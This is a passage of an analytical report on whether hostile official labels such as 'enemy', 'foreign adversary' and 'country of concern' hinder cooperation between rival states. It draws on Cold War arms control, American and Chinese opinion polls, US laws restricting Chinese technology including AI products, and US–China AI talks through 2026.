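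The new tone did not guarantee quick progress. The START negotiations on long-range missiles continued past Reagan's presidency, and the two governments did not sign a treaty until July 1991. Hunt and Reynolds say that military resistance to the INF Treaty in both capitals held the talks back. The case therefore supports the interests view more than the label view, although Gorbachev saw the Soviet Union's interests differently from his predecessors. Reagan may also have found it easier than a milder president to win support for the INF Treaty at home, since few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communism.

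### What Moscow called the United States

From the early Cold War until near its end, the KGB referred to the United States in its internal papers as the *glavny protivnik*, or "main adversary", which some English-language books translate as "main enemy". The term appears in files that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin copied and brought to Britain in 1992. KGB officers used it while Khrushchev accepted the test ban, Brezhnev signed SALT I and Gorbachev negotiated the INF Treaty. Because the label stayed the same, it can't explain why agreements came in some years and not in others.

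The label was also secret, which limits the comparison. The word "adversary" in a KGB cable could not insult an American president, alarm American voters or make a Soviet leader look weak for negotiating. It could only influence the people who read it, though the label, or at least the belief behind it, may have affected them. In the early 1980s Moscow ordered KGB officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, such as lights burning late in government offices. According to Matlock, the officers found no evidence and thought the task was a waste of time, but prudently did not say so, and the enemy image survived because nobody wanted to report that it was wrong.

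Soviet public language was abusive too. In the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Hot War of Words* (1984), Greerson McMullen collected about 30 hostile statements from the Soviet press and officials, most of them made in 1982 and 1983. One radio commentary accused American leaders of "criminal designs" against peace and humanity, and another compared the methods of the "militarists in Washington" to those of Hitler's men. McMullen concluded that Reagan's critics were unfair to single out the president's language, and that Reagan's toughness made open conflict less likely. The quotations support the first point, although the collection leaves out friendly statements and so can't show how typical these were. They offer little support for the second, since Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks four months before McMullen published the collection.

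The two governments insulted each other while their negotiators met in Geneva from 1981 to 1983. The delegations kept meeting despite the insults, but they had agreed on nothing by the time the Soviet side left.

### The order of events, and what three cases leave open

| Period | Label or description | Agreement | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | Kennedy speaks warmly of the Soviet people and calls communism "repugnant" | Hotline; Limited Test Ban Treaty | Missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter, consent to talks, speech, treaty |
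| 1969–72 | "Peaceful coexistence" | SALT I | Talks, treaty, then the shared description three days later |
| 1976 | Ford drops "détente" | Treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions | SALT II stalls, Ford drops the word, the smaller treaty follows |
| 1979–80 | Carter condemns Soviet aggression | SALT II, signed but not ratified | Treaty, trouble in the Senate, invasion, harsher words and suspension together |
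| 1983–84 | "Evil empire", then "Ivan and Anya" | None on arms | Hostile speech, deployment of missiles, Soviet walkout, friendly speech, no early return to talks |
| 1985–88 | Reagan still believes in the "evil empire" | INF Treaty | Gorbachev takes power, Soviet concessions, treaty, then "another time, another era" |
| Throughout | KGB's "main adversary" | All of the above | The label stays the same |

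The INF Treaty alone is enough to refute the strongest form of the label view, which holds that a state cannot reach serious arms agreements with a rival it publicly calls evil. In the three periods, no change of label clearly came first and then produced or destroyed an agreement. The closest case is the summer of 1963, when a conciliatory speech may have helped conclude a negotiation.

Hostile language could still make agreement less likely or slower. These cases are famous largely because they ended in treaties. Suppose that rival states had 40 chances to agree on arms limits, and that they succeeded in 5 of 20 under a hostile label and 10 of 20 under a mild one. The success rate would be half as high under the hostile label, but a historian would still find five treaties signed by governments that insulted each other. To measure the difference, the historian would also need to know about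 the 25 chances that failed, including talks that one side considered but never proposed, which leave few records.

In all three periods, unlike in most rivalries, each government could destroy the other within hours, and both knew it. An American president or a Soviet leader therefore had an unusually strong reason to put up with an insult. States quarrelling over tariffs, students or fishing grounds have less to lose by walking away from talks.

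## Whether labels change public opinion and limit leaders

In theory, when officials call a rival an enemy, newspapers and broadcasters repeat the word until voters believe it. If the president later wanted an agreement, voters would ask why anyone would bargain with an enemy, and the president would have to lose support or give up the agreement. Voters' opinion of the rival may matter more for tariff deals and student exchanges than it did for Cold War arms control, which presidents could defend as protection against nuclear war.

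### How voters could make a leader pay

Audience costs are the support that leaders lose at home when they publicly commit to something and then back down. Fearon developed the idea in 1994, mainly for crises in which one state threatens another. Michael Tomz tested it in 2007 by having Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign war. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had first threatened to intervene.

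Calling a rival an enemy is a vaguer commitment than threatening to fight, so voters may not notice when a leader departs from it. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. In experiments on territorial disputes published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of a government that did nothing after explicitly threatening force, but approved of vague tough talk even when the government did not act on it. Most labels are more like vague tough talk than explicit threats, so a leader might gain support by using a hostile label and lose little of it by dropping the label later.

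Leaders can also lose support to a politician who promises to be tougher, which political scientists call outbidding. In the 1976 Republican primaries, Reagan attacked Gerald Ford's Soviet policy in this way. Suppose that 60 percent of Arland's voters like a fishing agreement with Borland, but only 40 percent of the governing party's primary voters do. A challenger could win the nomination from the president by calling the agreement a surrender. If years of hostile labels had lowered primary voters' support from 55 percent, the labels would have made the agreement politically dangerous even though most of the country still favored it.

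### What Americans call China

Since 2012, Pew Research Center has asked Americans, "On balance, do you think of China as" "a partner", "a competitor" or "an enemy of the U.S." (*Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey*, 2026). *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives the percentage in each party who answered "enemy", counting independents with the party they lean towards.

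| Survey | Partner | Competitor | Enemy | Enemy, Republicans | Enemy, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 9 | 55 | 34 | 53 | 20 |
| January 2022 | 9 | 54 | 35 | 52 | 22 |
| Spring 2022 | 10 | 62 | 25 | 42 | 12 |
| Spring 2023 | 6 | 52 | 38 | 53 | 27 |
| Spring 2024 | 6 | 50 | 42 | 59 | 28 |
| Spring 2025 | 9 | 56 | 33 | 45 | 22 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 60 | 28 | 44 | 14 |

The Biden administration called China a competitor throughout its term, yet the share of Americans who called it an enemy ranged from 25 to 42 percent. Events explain these changes better than the label does. The share fell ten percentage points in early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and probably seemed the more obvious enemy to many Americans. It rose again after China's military exercises around Taiwan that August and the Chinese balloon's flight over the United States in February 2023.

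The latest decline had begun by spring 2025, more than six months before the White House published its softer strategy. Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* reports that the share among Republicans had dropped 14 points in a year. The previous survey was in April 2024, so some of that drop may have come before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump had campaigned on much higher tariffs against China while praising Xi Jinping, so Republicans could have taken either a harder or a softer view of China from him.

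Pew's next survey came in late January 2026, seven weeks after the strategy appeared. Republicans' views had hardly changed, and the decline came from Democrats. In March only 11 percent of Democrats were confident that Trump could make good decisions about China, compared with 71 percent of Republicans, so the Democrats were probably not copying his language. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found in late November, six months after Trump accepted "constructive strategic stability", that most Americans still chose a hostile label for China, with 28 percent considering it an enemy and another 32 percent calling it unfriendly. YouGov and Pew offer different answer options, so the two polls can't show a trend.

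Opinion during Trump's first term better fits the view that labels change public opinion. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists*, notes that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 45 percent in early 2018 to 67 percent in February 2020, before the coronavirus had spread widely in the United States. Mike Pompeo and John Bolton took senior posts in spring 2018 and began treating trade with China as a security matter. Trump's tweets about China turned towards security in 2019, and Google searches for news about a "Cold War" had surged by early 2020. Bulman also cites research by Adam Breuer and Alastair Iain Johnston, who found that descriptions of China as a revisionist power had spread from think tanks into the news media by 2018. Officials and experts therefore used this language before much of the public turned against China. But Americans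 were also hearing about the trade war, mass detentions in Xinjiang and the protests in Hong Kong, which could have turned them against China whatever officials called it.

### Support for cooperation

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent of 2,148 adults surveyed in July 2025 favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, up from 40 percent in 2024, while 44 percent preferred to limit the growth of its power. Support for cooperation rose 19 points among Democrats, to 66 percent, but was only 33 percent among Republicans.

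More Americans wanted cooperation as fewer called China an enemy, but one change did not necessarily cause the other. The Council suggests that Democrats disliked Trump's version of competition and that higher tariffs, which raised prices, made voters reconsider trade. If so, a confrontational policy made the public more willing to cooperate, contrary to the label view's prediction.

*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that support for cooperation with China had reached 57 percent by July 2026. Trump had by then been speaking warmly of Xi for months, but 63 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power. Among other Republicans, 57 percent favoured cooperation.

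These figures depend heavily on which answers pollsters offer. Smeltz and Dong report in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* that 60 percent of Americans chose to cooperate with China in some cases and limit its power in others when given that option, while only 18 percent chose cooperation alone. Many people in the 53 percent majority evidently had mixed feelings.

Americans agree more about a trade deal with China than about what to call it. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), based on polls in March and May, 37 percent called China a rival, 21 percent an adversary, 18 percent a necessary partner and 2 percent an ally. Yet 72 percent backed a deal in which the United States would lower tariffs and China would buy more American farm products. Among Republicans, 69 percent called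 China a rival or an adversary and 70 percent backed the deal, so at least 39 percent must have done both. But only 32 percent of Republicans chose "adversary", and nearly all of them could have been among the 30 percent who did not back the deal. The poll is therefore good evidence that people will support trade with a country they call a rival, but weak evidence about those who call it an adversary.

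Support for avoiding war also crosses party lines. The Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council surveyed 1,022 adults in autumn 2026 (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Survey of American Public Opinion on China*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that supporters of both parties called avoiding war with China a very important goal, although Republicans also wanted the United States to stay stronger than China. A president could probably defend a crisis hotline to either group.

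### Opinion in China

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China, carried out with the Carter Center. Overall, only 17 percent said the United States was a friend to China. On 12 May 2025, during the survey, the two governments announced that they had agreed to suspend most of the tariffs. The share who called the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the announcement to 20 percent after it, and support for friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent.

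The governments had agreed to cut tariffs but had not changed how they described each other, so this is evidence that conduct affects opinion. The evidence is limited because interviewers reached different people before and after the deal, and some Chinese respondents may have hidden their views. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) also supports this conclusion. It describes three survey experiments in China in which American trade barriers reduced support for trade and for cooperation on technology. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States specifically.

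The improvement in 2025 may not have lasted. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* found that Chinese feelings towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 on a 100-point scale in the second half of the year.

### Experiments with hostile messages

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message because researchers decide at random who reads it. In a 2019 experiment, the political scientist Rachel Myrick gave Americans a summary of an intelligence assessment of China. She found signs that Democrats and Republicans moved further apart when the summary came from the Trump administration.

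An experiment in September 2023 repeated the test on 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. One group read nothing. The others read a warning attributed to Biden's administration, Trump's administration or nonpartisan experts. It said that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its firms. The researchers then asked participants about military spending, limits on scientific exchange, cuts in trade and aid for strategic industries.

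The warning increased support for the tougher policy in all 24 estimates, which covered two parties, three messengers and four policies. The messenger's party made little difference. The largest exception was Biden's warning about China, which increased support for limiting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans on a five-point scale. This narrowed the gap between the parties, because Democrats had been less supportive of such limits. The warnings didn't significantly change how threatening people thought China was, perhaps because most already saw it as a threat.

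Limits on science and trade directly reduce opportunities for cooperation, so this experiment supports part of the label view. But the participants read a list of hostile acts rather than a label. A person might want to restrict scientific exchange after reading about stolen information even if the text had called China a partner.

Hostile messages can also affect people at home. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a Stanford study, analysed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and included a national survey and an experiment. It reports that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Exposure to such stories increased both support for hawkish policies and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans, even when the threat was to another country. The political scientist Robert Ralston likewise argues that a heightened sense of threat from China has produced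 hostility towards Asian Americans.

That resentment could reduce exchanges even if the law doesn't change. The Chicago Council says a growing sense of discrimination has made Chinese students less interested in American universities. The number enrolled peaked at nearly 370,000 in 2019 and has since fallen to just over 250,000, although the pandemic and visa restrictions also kept students away.

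Fear of China doesn't always make people want less contact with it. Bulman surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,016 Americans and found that those who feared conflict, or thought a new cold war had begun, had become less supportive of the tariffs on China since 2018. They tended to believe that trade makes war less likely. In a separate sample of 1,015, reading an argument for that belief reduced support for the trade war, except among people who already worried about security. Bulman thinks they already accepted the argument. These results fit Schelling's view that danger can be a reason to cooperate, though the national survey shows only a correlation.

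### Why a hawk may find compromise easier

A leader known for hostile words may lose less by compromising than a milder one. In Kenneth Schultz's 2005 mathematical model, voters cannot easily judge whether a friendly gesture to a rival is wise, so they consider who is making it. A dove, meaning a leader who usually prefers conciliation, might make the gesture whether or not it was a good idea, while a hawk would be more likely to wait for a good reason.

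Suppose that half of all possible agreements with Borland would be good for Arland. A dove signs 90 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones, while a hawk signs 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. When a dove signs, the chance that the agreement is good is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53

and when a hawk signs, it is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86

Voters therefore have good reason to trust the hawk's agreement more. But the hawk signs only 35 percent of possible agreements, while the dove signs 85 percent, so voters' greater trust in the hawk's agreements doesn't mean that electing hawks produces more cooperation.

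In survey experiments published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge a hypothetical president's attempt at reconciliation with a rival. The researchers described the president as either a hawk or a dove. Respondents had more confidence in the attempt when a hawk made it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate than before. The hawk kept this advantage even when the attempt failed. Reagan probably had the same advantage when he signed the 1987 missile treaty, and Trump may have it now. Most MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power, but most Republicans trust Trump to deal with China.

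A hostile label could therefore limit other politicians more than the leader who uses it. A milder successor would face voters who had heard for years that China was an enemy, but would lack the tough reputation that made the leader's compromises look safe. Older Republicans, who vote in primaries more often than younger ones, are the most likely to agree with the label. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 or over called China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of those under 50.

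### An experiment that would test the label

None of these experiments changes only the label and then measures support for a specific agreement. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to four groups. Everyone would read the same account of Borland's conduct, but two groups would read that Arland's president calls Borland a competitor, and the other two that the president calls it an enemy. One group in each pair would also read that the president then signed an agreement to share warnings of missile tests. The table gives imaginary approval ratings for the president.

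| President's earlier word for Borland | No agreement | Signs the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 50 percent | 58 percent |
| Enemy | 52 percent | 49 percent |

The president who said "competitor" gains 8 points by signing, while the one who said "enemy" loses 3. Using "enemy" instead of "competitor" has therefore reduced the political reward for cooperating by 11 points. But if hawks have the advantage that Mattes and Weeks found, the second president might gain more from signing than the first.

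Such an experiment would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11-point difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a 5-point difference, it would need about 3,100 in each group, or 12,500 in all, more than three times as many as in the 2023 experiment on warnings about China.

Researchers should also ask whether people support the agreement itself, because voters might like it while disliking a president who seems inconsistent. They could repeat the questions a few weeks later to see whether the effect lasts. An experiment in which people read a label once may understate the effect of hearing it for years, and Americans who already have firm views of China may react less to a label for it than to one for an imaginary country. The sample would also need enough primary voters to analyze separately, since a harder-line challenger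 can defeat a president with their votes alone.

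## What happens when the label is written into law

Hostile labels can limit cooperation directly when officials or legislators write them into binding rules. Since 2018, Congress, federal departments and a number of states have used three main labels for China in their laws and regulations: "foreign adversary", "covered nation" and "country of concern". Most of these rules restrict what Americans may buy, sell or invest in, and few affect contact between the two governments.

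### From an executive order to a list of countries

On 15 May 2019 Donald Trump declared a national emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks. His Executive Order 13873 (Federal Register, 2019) defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or person whose conduct has significantly harmed American national security or the safety of Americans, in either a "long-term pattern" or "serious instances". Because the test concerns conduct, officials need not prove that a government wishes the United States harm. The test is also broad enough that an ally caught stealing military secrets might meet it. The commerce secretary, who applies the test, has no duty to list every government that meets it.

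The order named no country, and the label does not by itself prohibit any deal. The secretary can block a purchase, import or use of technology only after finding both that a foreign adversary has some power over the supplier and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The secretary can also let a risky deal go ahead with safeguards.

Twenty months later, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, the Commerce Department named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Joe Biden kept the list. In June 2021 he replaced Trump's bans on TikTok and WeChat with a review of such apps, but his order, in the Federal Register (2021), repeated that the category included China. His officials had described China as a competitor in their strategic guidance three months earlier, so his administration was using a milder word in its strategy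 than in its regulations.

Companies worried about how far the category reached. The Commerce Department received 33 comment letters on the 2021 rule, and some warned that vague terms could discourage harmless deals, according to the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. The department clarified several definitions in December 2024 and added Macau to China's entry, but the category is still broad. Under the eCFR's *Definitions*, any citizen of a listed country counts as subject to a foreign adversary, wherever they live, unless they are also an American citizen or permanent resident. If a hospital in Ohio bought scheduling software written by a Chinese programmer in Toronto, the secretary could review the purchase, but it would stay legal unless the secretary found it risky. The first company whose products the department banned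 under this power was the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, in June 2024.

The eCFR puts the National Security Strategy first among the sources the secretary uses to decide whom to list. A label in a strategy can therefore influence a legal one. The softer strategy of December 2025 gave less support for listing China, but eight months later the list had not changed. It still named Maduro, whom American forces had seized in January 2026 and flown to New York for trial.

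### How other laws copied the category

Congress had its own list before Trump signed his order. In August 2018 it barred the Pentagon from buying certain magnets and tungsten products from any "covered nation", meaning North Korea, China, Russia or Iran. The text on GovInfo describes these as materials from "non-allied foreign nations", a much milder term than "adversary". The same four countries appear in rules on drones and in a ban on buying some circuit boards that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

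In April 2024 Congress used the list of covered nations, which it had drawn up for magnets, to define a "foreign adversary country" in the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The law makes it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute apps under the control of such a country. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he negotiated with Beijing. In January 2026 a new company led by American investors took over the business, and ByteDance kept just under the 20 percent stake at which the law would still have applied. The label did not prevent a deal with Beijing, and the threat of a ban gave Washington leverage in the negotiations.

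States use the label too. LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, lists bills on "foreign adversaries" that cover land in Louisiana, state contracts in Arizona and divestment in Illinois. Not all states define the term the same way. Virginia's 2023 law on farmland follows the commerce secretary's decisions, although the secretary's list applies only to the 2019 order and its rules. Florida's 2023 law, which uses the term "foreign country of concern", has its own list. If the secretary removed China from the federal list, Virginia's restriction on Chinese buyers would end but Florida's would remain.

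"Country of concern" is also the term in investment law. In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum technology. The Treasury's rules prohibit, among other things, investing in a Chinese company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In December 2025 Congress gave these limits a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) calls the investment act perhaps the defence act's most significant step towards separating the two economies. The investment act authorises $150 million a year for two years, about nine times what the Treasury had sought for such a programme in 2024 (Kraus, 2026).

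The definition in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* names the same six governments as the commerce secretary's list. A harsher label does not reliably mean a stricter rule. "Country of concern" sounds milder than "foreign adversary", but the investment rules forbid some deals outright, while the 2019 order requires a finding of risk first.

### The AI provisions of the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, has two sections aimed at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Neither uses the word "adversary".

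*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, gave the defence secretary 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. The term means any AI from DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that funds DeepSeek. It also includes AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, including any in which it holds at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use such AI to carry out a defence contract.

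The duty is much weaker for other companies. A "covered artificial intelligence company" includes any AI company based in a covered nation and companies on certain government lists. Within the same 30 days, the secretary had only to "consider" telling the department to remove products from such companies that the secretary thinks pose a national security risk. If the secretary considered this and did nothing, the Pentagon could lawfully keep using a model from another Chinese company, such as Alibaba. The secretary can also waive the bans case by case for research, for testing and evaluation, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for critical missions.

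According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, Congress gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service, from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research. This section is narrower than the Pentagon's ban, which covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including a model that a contractor runs on its own computers.

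The No Adversarial AI Act, which has the label in its title, would extend such limits to the whole federal government. John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2025 with one other Republican and two Democrats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). A federal council would list every AI product that a foreign adversary had developed. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes the bill as restricting agencies' use of these products.

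The duty on agencies looks weaker in the version that Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the Democratic sponsors, offered as an amendment to the House defence bill that August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) requires agency heads to "review and consider" the listed products for removal, and lets them make exceptions for research and testing. It again defines foreign adversaries as the covered nations, but also counts any company in which investors from those nations hold at least 20 percent, so a French developer would count if investors in Shanghai held that share. A developer could ask the council to take its product off the list by certifying that no foreign adversary had made it.

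Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "introduced" as of 3 August 2026. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Talks, joint testing and scientific exchange

None of these rules forbids American officials from meeting Chinese officials, and they did not prevent the AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026. The 2019 order could not have banned ordinary conversation, because it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars presidents from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the exchange of publications and other informational material.

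Joint testing of AI is legal too, but it would be easier for some agencies than others. If American and Chinese institutes agreed to run the same safety test on a DeepSeek model, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could take part, because the two sections of the defence act bind only the Pentagon, its contractors and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon would need a waiver, which its secretary may grant for testing that national security requires. Sending American software or technical data to Beijing for the test might require an export licence, under rules that do not depend on the adversary label.

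Scientific exchange is the form of cooperation that the labels come closest to restricting. In a 2022 law on research funding, Congress barred scientists who take part in certain recruitment schemes of a "foreign country of concern" from receiving federal research money. The definition in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19237* names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran. But Congress also told agencies that their policies should generally not stop scholars from giving talks, attending conferences or joining open and reciprocal research projects. In December 2024, almost four years after the Commerce Department named China a foreign adversary, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years but limited it to basic research.

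A legal listing can hinder talks that it does not forbid. In 2018 the State Department sanctioned Li Shangfu, a Chinese general, over purchases of Russian aircraft and missiles. It acted under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, which names Iran, Russia and North Korea as adversaries. Li became defence minister in March 2023, and Beijing refused to let him meet the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore that June while the sanctions stood. American officials replied, correctly, that the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but none took place. Beijing may also have wanted a reason to refuse, since it had already suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Xi removed Li in October and agreed to restore military talks the next month. Beijing's complaint was about the sanctions on Li, not the name of the act.

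### The Wolf Amendment

The American law that most directly restricts official cooperation with China contains no hostile label. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, put a clause into a spending act of April 2011. The clause bars NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral programmes or contracts with China, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Three months earlier, Barack Obama and Hu Jintao had agreed to expand exchanges on space, and Obama had invited a Chinese delegation to NASA.

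The clause soon led to a dispute over whether Congress can forbid talks. In May 2011 the science office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials in Washington. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law, and no court settled the question.

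Later versions of the clause allow bilateral work if NASA first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not leak sensitive technology or involve officials who took a direct part in human rights abuses. NASA used this route in late 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to study the lunar soil brought back by China's Chang'e-5 probe. In April 2025 the Chinese space agency chose Brown University and Stony Brook University among the first foreign borrowers. The clause does not cover multilateral meetings, so American and Chinese space officials can still attend the same conferences.

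This case fits poorly with the view that labels damage cooperation. Members of Congress who distrusted Beijing did not need a label to cut off a whole field of cooperation, and they did it while the president's strategy described relations with China warmly.

### China's counterpart laws

Chinese law mostly lists people and companies for what they have done. The Commerce Ministry announced an "unreliable entity list" on 31 May 2019, 16 days after Trump's order, and issued rules for it in September 2020. The ministry can list foreign companies that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that cut off Chinese companies in breach of normal market practice. It can then bar them from trading with or investing in China. The first companies it listed, in February 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, over arms sales to Taiwan.

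The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It allows countermeasures when a foreign state uses pretexts to "contain or suppress" China, imposes discriminatory measures on Chinese citizens or organisations, and interferes in China's internal affairs. Officials can then refuse visas, freeze assets and ban dealings with people or organisations that helped to make or carry out those measures. Chinese companies can sue anyone who complies with the foreign measures, so a multinational bank can face penalties in one country or the other. In July 2021 Beijing used the law to sanction its first targets, including Wilbur Ross, who had been commerce secretary when his department named China a foreign adversary.

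Neither instrument names the United States or creates a category of hostile states. This fits Chinese officials' habit of not calling Washington an "enemy", but Beijing can still take measures against the whole country, as it did when it banned sales of gallium to the United States. Its lists are also easier to use in bargaining, because government departments can suspend or cancel countermeasures under the 2021 law when circumstances change. Beijing suspended penalties on some American companies as part of its trade truces with Trump in 2025.

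### How China could come off the American lists

| Rule | What it restricts | How China could come off it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's foreign adversaries | Technology deals that the commerce secretary finds too risky | The secretary publishes a new list, or the president ends the emergency |
| Covered nations | Pentagon purchases of some magnets, metals and circuit boards | An act of Congress |
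| TikTok law | Distribution of apps that a listed country controls | An act of Congress |
| Countries of concern (investment) | American investment in Chinese AI, chips and similar technology | An act of Congress |
| Foreign countries of concern (research) | Federal money for scientists in certain foreign recruitment schemes | An act of Congress; the secretary of state can only add countries |
| Wolf Amendment | NASA's bilateral work with China | Congress leaves it out of the next spending act |

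Removing a label from a statute takes another act of Congress, which normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Removal is even harder when other laws refer to the section that contains the label. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court said that when Congress refers to a specific section of another statute, it usually adopts that section as it stood at the time. If Congress took China off the covered-nation list, the TikTok law, which refers to that list, might still treat China as an adversary.

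Procedure cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the two measures that are easiest to remove are still in place. The commerce secretary could drop China from the list in a day, and Congress could let the Wolf Amendment lapse but has renewed it for 15 years. Members of Congress gain little from a vote that an opponent could describe as clearing China, and a commerce secretary who removed China from the list would face the same accusation.

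Trump has softened the language around the label without changing its legal effect. The 2019 emergency lapses unless he renews it every May. The Federal Register's *Notice of May 9, 2025* (2025) refers twice to "foreign adversaries." The Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), which he signed three days before his talks with Xi in Beijing, refers to transactions involving "a foreign country or foreign national" and omits "adversaries." The White House probably meant this as a courtesy before the visit. But the emergency continued, the definition in the order stayed the same, and China was still on the secretary's list in August.

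Congress did not follow his example. On 20 May, six days after Xi announced "constructive strategic stability", the Senate Intelligence Committee reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that would ban intelligence agencies from using "adversary" ground vehicles and limit Chinese products and services. A president who wants better relations can still loosen the policy without changing the label. Trump did so when he delayed enforcing the TikTok law, and Kraus describes his approval of advanced chip sales to China as a notable exception to the trend of decoupling.

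Congress can also write cooperation into law. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the Nunn-Lugar programme began as a proposed amendment to the annual defence act, the same kind of law that now bans DeepSeek. The programme paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991. Kraus's survey of the AI provisions in the 2026 act mentions none that funds or authorises joint work with China.

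## AI safety talks between the United States and China

American law classifies China as a foreign adversary, but officials can still legally discuss the dangers of AI with their Chinese counterparts. They have done so on and off since 2024, while Washington's general description of the relationship changed from "strategic competition" to "constructive strategic stability". The table lists each official step with the language used at the time.

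| Date | Washington's language about China | Official step on AI | How the governments recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Strategic competition" | First government talks, in Geneva | Separate readouts, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | "Strategic competition" | Agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | In both readouts |
| 2025 | An aim of countering Chinese influence over AI rules; a softer security strategy in December | No official talks | Nothing to record |
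| May 2026 | "Constructive strategic stability" | Agreement to hold talks again | A Chinese announcement; American officials spoke of it in interviews |
| September 2026 | The same phrase | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | In both governments' lists of results |
| November 2026 | A "constructive relationship", alongside tighter chip controls | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Mostly spoken |

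### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023. A Carnegie Endowment commentary recounts that Biden again called Xi a "dictator" at his press conference afterwards, and that China's foreign ministry protested. The word describes a leader, not a state, but is at least as insulting as "adversary". Both governments went ahead with the plan anyway, and VOV World's *China, US reach five-point consensus following Wang-Blinken meeting* lists the AI dialogue among the points that Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed on the following April.

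The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 percent.

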